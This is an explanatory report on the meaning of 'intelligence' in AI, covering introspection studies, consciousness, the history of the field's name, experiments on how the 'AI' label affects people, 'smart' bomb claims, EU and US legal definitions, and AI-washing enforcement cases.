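A fire alarm panel also detects an anomaly and shows where it is. I think these experiments establish a patchy form of self-awareness in the monitoring sense. It is less clear whether the models have a model of themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence that models have special access to their own states as mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same information. But Siyuan Song and colleagues found that when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

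Newer tests also give mixed results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have information about their own tendencies that an outside observer could not infer. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not the researchers had injected a concept, although a better prompt greatly improved its detection of injected concepts. A model may therefore have information about itself that it doesn't report when asked.

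None of this tests for conscious experience, and Lindsey leaves that question open. The model's remarks about how an injected thought feels may be entirely made up. People also make up accounts of their own thinking. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that had demonstrably played no part in them. If intelligence required accurate reports of one's own mental processes, people would often not count as intelligent.

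### Can there be intelligence without consciousness?

The simplest argument for separating intelligence from consciousness is that each seems to occur without the other. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to follow a conversation or solve the easiest puzzle, but can still be in pain. People with blindsight, who have damage to the part of the brain that handles vision, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when researchers persuade them to guess where an object there is, many point to it far more accurately than chance would predict. Some useful processing evidently happens without the experience that normally accompanies it. A chess engine may be a purer example of intelligence without consciousness, though nobody can prove that it feels nothing.

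There is also a practical reason to define intelligence separately from consciousness: we can measure how well a system copes with new problems, but we have no agreed way to detect experience in a machine. If "intelligent" meant "conscious", we couldn't say whether any machine was intelligent, and we would confuse the important question of what it feels with the question of what it can do. Separating these questions also protects those who can feel but can't do much. If people treated intelligence as proof of an inner life, they might take a lack of intelligence as proof that there was no inner life to consider.

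But ability and experience may be less independent than these cases suggest. People with blindsight rarely use visual information they aren't conscious of unless someone prompts them to guess. They won't usually reach for a glass they don't consciously see. This suggests that conscious perception helps people use information for whatever they are doing, which is close to what the adaptation view means by intelligence. Perhaps anything that could use information as flexibly as we do would have to be conscious.

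In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) treat self-awareness as part of the highest intelligence, the kind that produces symphonies and quantum mechanics. They list four ingredients besides language: invention, complex inference, a body, and self-awareness. They think many animals have all four to some degree, so human intelligence doesn't differ in kind from theirs. In their view, chatbots lack a body and, apparently, awareness.

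Pothos and Widdows would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home from more than 100 kilometres away, any more than they would call a person intelligent for learning to walk. The pigeon's skill, like the dung beetle's, came from evolution. By the same reasoning, a homing missile is no more intelligent for its skill, which came from engineers.

The weakness of the argument about symphonies and quantum mechanics is that all its examples come from one species. Everyone who has written a symphony was self-aware, but they also shared many other human traits that composing doesn't require. To show that awareness was necessary, we would need to know what it contributed that nothing else could have. Language models have since solved major open problems in mathematics, so either that kind of achievement doesn't require awareness or the models have some. Pothos and Widdows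 might say that solving a problem somebody else has posed is a lesser achievement than inventing quantum mechanics. They may be right, but then the missing ingredient sounds more like invention than awareness.

The disagreement is mainly about whether consciousness contributes something to thinking that an unconscious process could not. If it does, machines without consciousness will fail at certain tasks, and it should be possible to say which ones, though nobody has yet named one that has held up. If it doesn't, consciousness may still matter a great deal for how we should treat a system, but it doesn't make the system more or less intelligent.

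### Is there more to intelligence than solving problems?

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document from two departments of the Catholic Church's central administration, compares human and artificial intelligence and objects to using the same word for both. It says that "intelligence" in AI refers to producing appropriate responses, however the machine arrives at them, while human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, emotions, relationships and moral life. It therefore concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

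The note uses the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas's distinction between *ratio*, which is reasoning from step to step, and *intellectus*, which is the direct grasp of a truth. A chess engine could at most have *ratio*. The note also claims that only a human being can be self-aware enough to listen to a conscience. This kind of self-awareness involves more than monitoring or having a self-model, because it includes judging one's own conduct.

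Block would share the Vatican's complaint about ignoring how a machine produces its answers. But the complaint shows only that we need to examine the process, not that the process involves no thinking. The Vatican bases that conclusion on other claims. One is that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which later machines might disprove. Another is that human beings are a union of body and soul made in the image of God, which no test of a machine could confirm or refute. The Vatican also bases human worth on something other than ability, and a reader who doesn't share its religious belief can still accept one of the note's reasons for caution. If people equate intelligence with useful output, they may start to judge one another's worth by output too, which would leave an unconscious patient with none.

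The second statement, published in Terence Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that a rapid supply of solutions will cut this process short.

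The declaration is about what people understand once a problem has been solved. It makes no claim about consciousness or about whether AI systems understand their own proofs, which is Searle's question. A machine could understand its proof perfectly and leave everyone else no wiser, or it could teach mathematicians a great deal with a proof it did not understand at all. Still, the medallists' argument resembles Chollet's point about chess, because a solved problem may be weaker evidence of insight when the solver is not a person.

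Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof spans thousands of pages and decades of work, and Nguyen says no individual mathematician can fully absorb it. If mathematicians understand the theorem, they do so as a community. Those who argued that the Chinese room understands Chinese relied on the same idea, that a system can understand something no single part of it does.

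## Is "artificial intelligence" a misleading name for narrow software?

People who buy software see the words "artificial intelligence" in an advertisement and form an idea of what the product can do, but they rarely ask whether it understands anything. Critics have argued for half a century that names like this mislead people, and some now refuse to use the term. Its defenders answer that it is the ordinary name of a research field that has produced narrow programs from the start.

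### How the field got its name

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon, 1955) suggested that ten men spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College. The four proposers started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

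The proposal lists seven aspects of "the artificial intelligence problem": programming computers well, language, networks of artificial neurons, the efficiency of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. None is a single task such as chess. The item on efficiency even counts against some later narrow programs. Trying every possible answer in turn can solve a well-defined problem, but the proposers called this method inefficient and wanted a theory that would exclude it.

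The field's founders also defined the problem in a way that includes narrow systems. *The limits of machine intelligence*, by Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, reports that the definition requires only that a machine do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. A chess program satisfies both this definition and Minsky's later formula. The founding document therefore gives some support to both sides, because its aims were general but its definition did not require generality.

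John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence". In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he says "I had to call it something" and that he vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before but could never trace it. His recollections in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) make the choice sound more deliberate. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, and Shannon ruled out any title that mentioned machine intelligence because he did not want to seem arrogant. They called the book *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. For the summer project, he wanted a name that would "nail the flag to the mast".

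In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays about the field, McCarthy wrote that he had also invented the term partly to escape association with "cybernetics", Norbert Wiener's name for the study of control and feedback. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. One of Wiener's main examples of a machine with a purpose was the homing torpedo. The term was therefore partly an attempt to separate computer programs from devices like missiles and thermostats, though people now dispute whether it applies to those devices too.

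McCarthy denied that the name implied anything human. According to the same review, the Dartmouth group considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks. When the museum's interviewer spoke of computers that "imitate" intelligence, McCarthy objected to the word. He said we relate intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. These are memories from three to five decades later, and McCarthy admitted in 1987 that he had not checked them against documents, but they agree with the definition in the proposal.

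Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had the most advanced programs at Dartmouth, kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years instead of adopting the name "artificial intelligence." According to McCarthy, people eventually accepted that it was important for the field's name to express its long-term goal. The name also helped with funding. When he and Minsky told the head of an MIT laboratory in 1958 that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence project, he responded with enthusiasm instead of a blank stare. McCarthy credited this to the Dartmouth project and the name it had publicized.

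As the name of a long-term goal, "artificial intelligence" describes what researchers hope to build. The only working programs with results at the Dartmouth workshop were one by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in logic and one by Arthur Samuel that played checkers. The term therefore covered narrow programs from its first summer, as steps towards something broader. But a customer who sees it on a finished product has no reason to read it as the name of a goal.

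### The charge

Put as an argument, the complaint against the name has four steps:

1. The words "artificial intelligence" imply a mind, or at least an ability that extends beyond one task.
2. Buyers and the public therefore expect more from a product with this label than from the same product under another name.
3. A narrow product cannot do what they expect.
4. Sellers gain from the mistake, so they have a reason to keep the label.

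Nobody disputes that a narrow product can do only a few things. The other steps in the argument are claims about how people react to words, and critics differ widely in how much importance they give these claims.

The earliest well-known version of this criticism came from inside the field and concerned researchers rather than customers. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, who later called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent, objected to researchers giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the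 passage from an article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who counts such names among the common fallacies in thinking about AI.

One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's puzzle-solving program. He thought that the name "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less needless excitement. The renaming test works well for narrow systems because it removes only what the name contributed. Deep Blue would still have beaten Kasparov if IBM had called it "G0034". But McDermott meant the test for programs and their parts, and he used the field's name in his title.

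Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley, extended the complaint to the field in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence – The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He argued that most of what the public calls AI is machine learning, which companies had used for years to detect fraud and recommend products. He worried less that customers would overpay than that engineers would work on the wrong thing. He described an ultrasound that showed white spots near the heart of his unborn child, which a geneticist took as a sign of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the statistics behind this warning came from an older machine with a lower resolution, and concluded that the spots were probably noise. To avoid such errors, engineers need to track where data came from and whether it still applies, and imitating a human mind does not help them do that.

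In 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". The announcement, Tech Policy Press' *Artifice and Intelligence*, attributes the spread of these terms to technology companies' marketing campaigns and market control. By this account, the products contain no new scientific discovery and instead apply enormous processing power to data that companies collected because governments failed to stop them. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* similarly argues that humanlike language in general oversells a system and draws attention away from the people responsible when the system gives a wrong or even deadly answer.

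The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. They treat "AI" as a marketing term that does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, and they prefer to call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Their main target is the general-purpose language model, so their objection would stand even if people stopped calling chess engines AI.

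Two consumer and privacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, are more concerned with how the term affects lawmaking. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, list things that people call AI, including chatbots, spam filters, number-plate readers, fingerprint locks, Google Maps and software that sets rents. Lawmakers who want to regulate one of these hear that they are endangering a cure for cancer, because the same term covers both rent software and medical research. Williams and Winters compare this to writing one set of rules for children's bicycles and commercial airliners because both are vehicles.

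This last complaint does not depend on the first step of the argument, because a term can be too broad without being false. A legislator could be sure that no software has a mind and still fail to see that a bill about rents has nothing to do with cancer research. Similarly, calling a bicycle a "vehicle" misleads nobody, but "vehicle" would be a bad term to base a safety law on.

### What its defenders can say

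McCarthy answered part of this charge in *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), notes for a debate with the mathematician James Lighthill. He described artificial intelligence as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their applications and from how humans or animals realise them. On this reading, the name "AI program" means that the program came out of that study, not that it is intelligent, much as a space blanket is named for the space research that produced it.

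Many compound names are not literally accurate. A computer virus is not alive, and a seahorse is not a horse. The word "artificial" is also ambiguous, because artificial light is light but artificial flowers are not flowers. Someone who reads "artificial intelligence" in the second sense expects an imitation, not a mind. But people already know what a seahorse is, so its name doesn't mislead them. They don't know how a program that screens job applications works, and may have to judge it mostly by its name.

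Experts, at least, can use the term without being misled. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) ranks "AI machines" by their ability to learn but insists that none of them is "the slightest bit intelligent", so it keeps the name while rejecting its literal meaning. It does object to an international report that, it claims, defined AI so broadly as to include any software. Shevlin and colleagues found the Dartmouth wording useful as an umbrella definition, and pointed out that experts have a more exact term, "artificial narrow intelligence", for systems like Deep Blue. Buyers could learn what they need from that term, but advertisers have little reason to call a product "narrow".

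The old complaint also fits fewer products than it used to. In 2005, a buyer who expected a program labelled "AI" to hold a conversation, write a letter and help with a child's homework would have been disappointed by everything on sale. General-purpose language models now do all of this, so the expectation is often correct. But the success of these models may make the label more misleading for the narrow products that remain. A customer who has talked to a language model may assume that an "AI" washing machine contains something similar, when it may contain only a sensor and a few rules for choosing a cycle. People in 2005 had seen such abilities only in films, so they had less reason to expect them in a washing machine.

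### What the label does in experiments

*Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies, mostly with British participants, that tested what people infer from a name by changing nothing else. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or "decision support system", with no description of any system. They then rated how much they agreed with statements such as that it "has intentions".

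People rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, which supports the idea that the name implies a mind. They also rated it as more capable than "algorithm", "automated system", "machine learning" or "sophisticated statistical model", but they rated "computer" and "computer program" as highly capable too. The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in perceived capability and 14% of the variation in perceived humanlikeness, so most of the variation had other causes.

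The participants then compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Here the label made no significant difference. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated tasks was about 1.8 points. With only about 40 people per term, the study could easily have missed an effect of a quarter of a point. Langer and colleagues suspect that an explicit comparison with a human makes people treat every term as "not a human". Still, the result is some evidence against the critics' claim that the name exaggerates what a system can do compared with a person.

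In the second study, 622 people read about a decision at work made by either a human manager or a system with one of six names. The manager or system either assigned a factory employee to check a piece of machinery or judged a call-centre employee by the content and tone of recorded calls. People trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model", and considered it less fair than "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model". A longer questionnaire about the justice of the procedure showed no effect of the name.

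Those differences in trust and fairness apply only to the call-centre task, which the analysis used as its baseline. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system name in that task and the worst in the factory. A name that reassures people about one use can evidently put them off another, so the words "artificial intelligence" are unlikely to have a single effect.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Thomas Kosch and colleagues gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. They told some of them that an adaptive AI was helping, although no AI was present. These people expected to do better, and after finishing the puzzles they still believed the AI had helped. People can therefore credit an AI with help they never received. But the experiments compared the supposed AI with no help at all, so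 they don't show that the name "AI" raises expectations more than "computer program" would.

In contrast, Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu reported in their 2024 purchase study that Americans were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned artificial intelligence. In one experiment, the descriptions of a television were identical apart from those words. Lower emotional trust seemed to explain the effect, which was stronger for products and services that people feel nervous about buying, such as medical devices and financial services. Participants said what they would buy but did not spend money.

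The experiments support the claim that the name makes software seem humanlike, are mixed on whether it makes people overestimate the software's ability, and count against the assumption that the label always helps sellers. They provide little evidence about investors and corporate buyers, who may react differently from the public. Tech Monitor repeats a developers' joke that what others call AI becomes linear regression, a very old method of fitting a line to data, when someone has to implement it. The timing of the research also matters, because Langer and colleagues published their results before ChatGPT came out, when many of their participants knew the phrase mainly from the news and fiction.

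### Finding a better word

Williams and Winters want to use "automated systems" as the general term, with more specific names such as "facial recognition system" where they apply. Jordan would call much of what is now labeled AI "machine learning". Others say "algorithm" or "statistics". Applying these terms to the systems from the start of the report shows how hard it is to replace "artificial intelligence".

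| Term | Thermostat | Deep Blue | AlphaFold | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Algorithm | Fits only if it runs a program | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Machine learning | Does not fit | Hardly fits, since people supplied most of its knowledge | Fits | Fits |
| Statistical model | Does not fit | Does not fit, since it searches | Fits in part | Fits in part |
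| Artificial narrow intelligence | Most people would say no | Fits | Fits | Fits only on a strict view of generality |

"Automated system" avoids any suggestion of a mind, but it covers everything in the table, so it is at least as broad as "artificial intelligence". Williams and Winters would probably not mind that breadth, because their scheme relies mainly on the specific names. The term also describes AlphaFold poorly, since nobody had a routine for predicting protein structures that a machine could take over.

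"Machine learning" is too narrow a term, because it excludes programs that people have called AI since the 1950s. It is also no less metaphorical than "artificial intelligence". Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, argues that words like "training", "learning" and "deciding" distort debates about responsibility, because officials who believe that software can understand a case may let it rule on social benefits. The Georgetown center stopped using "machine learning", Jordan's preferred term, as well as "AI".

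Computer scientists use "algorithm" to mean a precise procedure, but according to Communications of the ACM, the public knows it as "a mysterious agent making dubious decisions". Langer's participants nevertheless trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" to judge employees, so a word's sinister reputation in the press doesn't necessarily predict how people respond to it in a questionnaire.

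Specific names work best because buyers can tell from "spam filter" or "chess engine" what the product does, and they don't expect it to do unrelated tasks. Such names are hardest to find for general-purpose systems, which have no single task to name. For narrow software, it is usually easy to replace "AI" with something more informative. A seller who prefers "AI" presumably believes it sells better, whether or not the experiments support that belief.

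### "Smart" bombs

Armed forces and weapons makers had a similar dispute over the word "smart". People choose the target for a laser-guided bomb and aim a laser at it, usually from an aircraft, and the bomb steers towards the spot of light. In early 1991 the United States and its allies used such weapons in Operation Desert Storm, a 43-day air campaign against Iraq, and the makers and the Defense Department afterwards praised their performance. Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to check. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compares many of these claims with the available data.

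| Claim | Who made it | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| "One target, one bomb" for the most advanced laser guidance system | Texas Instruments, and then defence officials | In a sample of 20 targets, every one received at least two laser-guided bombs. The average was four and the maximum ten |
| 80% of the bombs dropped by F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets | Defense Department | A planned strike had a 41% to 60% chance of hitting |
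| A 98% success rate for launching Tomahawk cruise missiles | Defense Department | The figure described launches and implied an accuracy that the missiles did not have |
| The A-6E aircraft found and destroyed targets "in any weather, day or night" | Grumman | Clouds, haze, humidity, smoke and dust limited its sensors, and in bad weather it could use only less accurate, unguided bombs |

The F-117 figures show how a plausible number can mislead. The 80% hit rate covered only bombs that aircraft dropped, but a scheduled mission had a 75% chance of dropping one. Multiplying the two gives 60%, the top of GAO's range. About a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. If those were all misses, the rate falls to about 40%, close to the bottom of the range.

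GAO called the F-117's hit rate highly effective and found that small targets clearly needed fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones. Crews often dropped several bombs before anyone had assessed the damage, so the bomb counts don't prove that one bomb would have failed. But the allies also relied on unguided weapons. On average, each target they destroyed had received 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. Guided weapons made up 8% of the munitions and about 84% of their cost, so their makers had plenty to gain from a good reputation.

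Many of the failures resemble those of other narrow systems. A guided bomb cannot detect that it is heading for the wrong building. The weapons worked well under the conditions they required, but crews often lacked those conditions. They flew higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which put more cloud and smoke between the laser and the target and made it harder to see what they were attacking.

When GAO published a summary in 1996, newspapers went further than GAO had. One headline read "'Smart' Weapons Flunked". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that the summary gave the impression that precision weapons did no better than older and cheaper ones. The word "smart" had made it easier to believe that a bomb did not need good weather, and it then made a useful weapon with limits look like a failure.

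It is less clear how much the word "smart" itself misled anyone. The claim "one target, one bomb" would have been just as wrong if everyone had called the product a laser-guided bomb. The defence officials who repeated it were expert buyers who knew how the weapon worked, so a more literal name would probably not have protected them. GAO could check the claim because it was about a number of bombs. Nobody could have checked in the same way whether the bombs were smart, and a seller who promises only "artificial intelligence" also avoids that kind of check.

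GAO's *Precision Guided Munitions* describes Army plans for a weapon officially named the "Brilliant Antiarmor Submunition". It was to find its own targets by sound, heat and short-wave radar, without anyone pointing a laser at them. "Brilliant" is more flattering than "smart", but here it marked a real difference in what the weapon could do.

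## When do laws and regulators treat an "AI" label as false?

The main legal definitions of artificial intelligence include narrow systems, so a company that calls its spam filter AI is using the term much as the law does. Some companies have still faced legal trouble over claims about AI, usually because the product they described did not exist or did not work as they said.

### What counts as an AI system

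One widely used definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for some objective, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. The OECD adds that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt once in use.

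Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has nearly the same wording. The main difference is that autonomy and adaptiveness are part of the definition itself. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements:

| Element | How the guidelines interpret it |
|---|---|
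| Machine-based | Runs on any kind of computing hardware, including quantum computers and even biological material that computes |
| Autonomy | Required, but easy to satisfy: a person may type in the input, as long as nobody dictates the exact output |
| Adaptiveness | Optional: the Act says that a system "may" go on learning in use, so it need not |
| Objectives | Either written into the system or deducible from its behaviour |
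| Inference | Indispensable, and the main difference between AI and other software |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Influence on an environment | The outputs affect physical objects or digital spaces |

None of the seven elements requires breadth, understanding or consciousness. The definition allows objectives that someone deduces from a system's behaviour, which is close to how Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow identified the purpose of a torpedo in 1943. It also doesn't follow the adaptation view, because a program can qualify even if it never learns after it goes on sale.

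Whether a system meets the definition depends mostly on whether it "infers". If the word only meant deriving an output from an input, a pocket calculator would qualify. The European Commission therefore applies it mainly to the period when developers build the system. In machine learning, the system works out from data how to do the task. The Commission's guidelines give a spam filter as their first example. In the other accepted approach, experts encode their knowledge and the system reasons from it, as early programs for medical diagnosis did.

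### Software that falls outside

An explanatory passage in the Act, recital 12, says that the definition should not cover "simpler traditional software systems" or systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission describes four groups of software that it considers outside the definition:

- Basic data processing. A database that finds last month's customers follows explicit instructions, and a sales dashboard summarises figures without recommending anything. Neither learns, reasons or models at any stage.
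- Improvements to established mathematical methods. A program may use machine learning to speed up a weather simulation or share out a satellite's bandwidth. The guidelines exclude such programs because they improve the efficiency of a calculation and don't adjust how they make decisions "in an intelligent way".
- Classical heuristics. These are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. The example is a chess program that uses minimax, which means choosing the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's strongest replies, and judges positions with a formula written in advance.
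- Simple prediction. A program might forecast tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. The guidelines accept that such programs may technically use machine learning, but exclude them because a basic statistical rule can perform as well.

The chess example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, and minimax is a search method. They also accept medical programs that apply rules supplied by experts, although recital 12 excludes systems based only on human-defined rules. The guidelines may accept the medical programs because they combine their rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, but a chess program does the same when it combines the rules of the game with its scoring formula to find a move.

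The guidelines also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This resembles the "AI effect", in which people stop calling something intelligent once computers can do it. We can't tell from a method's age whether it infers anything, though a regulator may have good reason to leave familiar software alone, since people have had time to discover its faults.

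These difficulties may not last, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission approved draft guidelines four days later. The final text, which followed in July, warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no complete list of AI systems is possible.

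### The five test systems under EU law

The table applies the EU wording to the five systems from the start of the report. The classifications are my reading of the guidelines, not official decisions.

| System | Is it an AI system under Article 3(1)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, if it only switches at a set temperature | It follows a rule that a person wrote |
| Heat-seeking missile | Probably not, if it only follows a steering rule | Engineers fixed the rule, though a seeker trained to recognise aircraft in images would probably qualify |
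| Chess engine | Probably not for Deep Blue, but yes for most current engines | Deep Blue relied mainly on search and knowledge that people supplied, while current engines have learned to judge positions |
| AlphaFold | Yes | It learned from known protein structures how to predict new ones |
| General-purpose language model | Yes | It learned from text how to generate more |

This line is nearly the same as the one between systems that follow a short, known rule and systems that have to search or use learned patterns. The exception is Deep Blue, which searches but probably isn't AI under the guidelines, even though a modest spam filter is.

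That result makes sense given the definition's purpose, which is to identify software that may need regulation rather than to rank machines by intelligence. It is what Wang called a working definition. The European Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the Act. Obligations depend mostly on risk, for instance whether a system helps decide whom to hire. General-purpose models have a separate chapter of rules, but a system doesn't have to be general to count as AI.

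The missile's classification has little practical effect, because Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A seeker that uses trained image recognition could meet the Act's definition of an AI system and still be exempt.

### Who selects the target?

American weapons policy classifies weapons by their autonomy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Neither definition mentions intelligence. The directive has separate requirements for weapons that use AI, but a weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

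The department requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defensive systems don't need this extra review.

The directive classes "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only their chosen targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. The Congressional Research Service gives certain guided missiles as examples of these munitions. If a crew fired the same missile into an area to attack whatever it found there, the missile would seem to be selecting its own target. Its classification therefore depends partly on how people use it.

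An operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of one model. The directive does not cover laser-guided munitions because it classifies them as manually guided. That would exclude the laser-guided "smart" bombs used in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq.

A very narrow weapon can be autonomous by this standard. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that finds and attacks enemy radar transmitters. Harpy searches for one kind of signal, but it is arguably autonomous because no operator picks the individual transmitter. The quadcopters that Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025 were more sophisticated, with computer vision and the ability to adjust their course after losing contact with their pilots.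 But they seem semi-autonomous because operators still selected the final target groups.

The definitions are due to change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon system to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even when a separate drone or missile carries out the attack. Just Security wants clearer limits on what counts as a specific target group. For example, if a tank formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. Neither proposal would make the definitions depend on how intelligent the weapon is.

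### False claims to investors

"AI washing" means advertising a product as using AI when it doesn't, or overstating what its AI does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, announced its first such cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers.

Delphia, an investment adviser, said that it used machine learning to analyse clients' own data, such as their spending and social media activity, when choosing investments. The SEC found that it had not used the data in this way. Another firm, Global Predictions, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found these statements false or misleading. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

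The shopping app Nate let customers buy from online shops without going through each shop's checkout. The company said that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025 the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* announced a criminal indictment of Nate's former chief executive, Albert Saniger, for allegedly misleading investors about the technology.

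According to the indictment, Saniger had bought technology from another company, but it could never complete purchases consistently (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors put the real rate of automation at "effectively zero percent" and alleged that contractors overseas made the purchases by hand. The indictment does not prove these allegations.

If the allegations are right, a customer might have received the trainers and noticed nothing wrong. On the task view, the service as a whole succeeded, but the intelligence belonged to the contractors. Morris and colleagues would put such a service in their "No AI" row, alongside people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Investors had a strong reason to care whether software or people did the work, because software can handle many more orders at little extra cost, while a company that relies on people has to keep hiring.

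*Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, by the law firm White & Case, discusses Nate alongside Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company that the SEC charged in January 2025 over statements about its AI product. It suggests that regulators are more likely to allege fraud when they have evidence about who owns the technology, how much of the work people do, and what the company did not tell investors. An investigator can check these facts without a theory of intelligence.

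### Apple and the missing Siri features

In the summer of 2024 Apple began advertising "Apple Intelligence", a set of AI features for its phones and computers that was to include a much improved version of its voice assistant, Siri. Buyers of the new iPhones later sued. Their lawyers' *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Clarkson Law Firm, 2026) says that Apple showed the improved Siri working in presentations and commercials, although its new features were not available when the phones went on sale. In March 2025 Apple told customers that those features would come later.

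Apple replied that its marketing was not misleading. It had already delivered nearly two dozen other Apple Intelligence features, and said it had told customers from the outset that features would arrive over time. The buyers could cite the National Advertising Division, an American industry body that reviews advertisements, which had concluded that the words "available now" implied that the new Siri was available at launch.

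Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the case, which covers about 37 million phones. Buyers can claim $25 per phone, but the payment could fall, or rise to as much as $95, depending on how many people claim. If the court grants the largest fees the lawyers may request, about $174 million will be left after costs, enough to pay $25 each on about 7 million phones. Claimants must show that they expected a Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it, so disappointment with how intelligent Siri seemed would not be enough.

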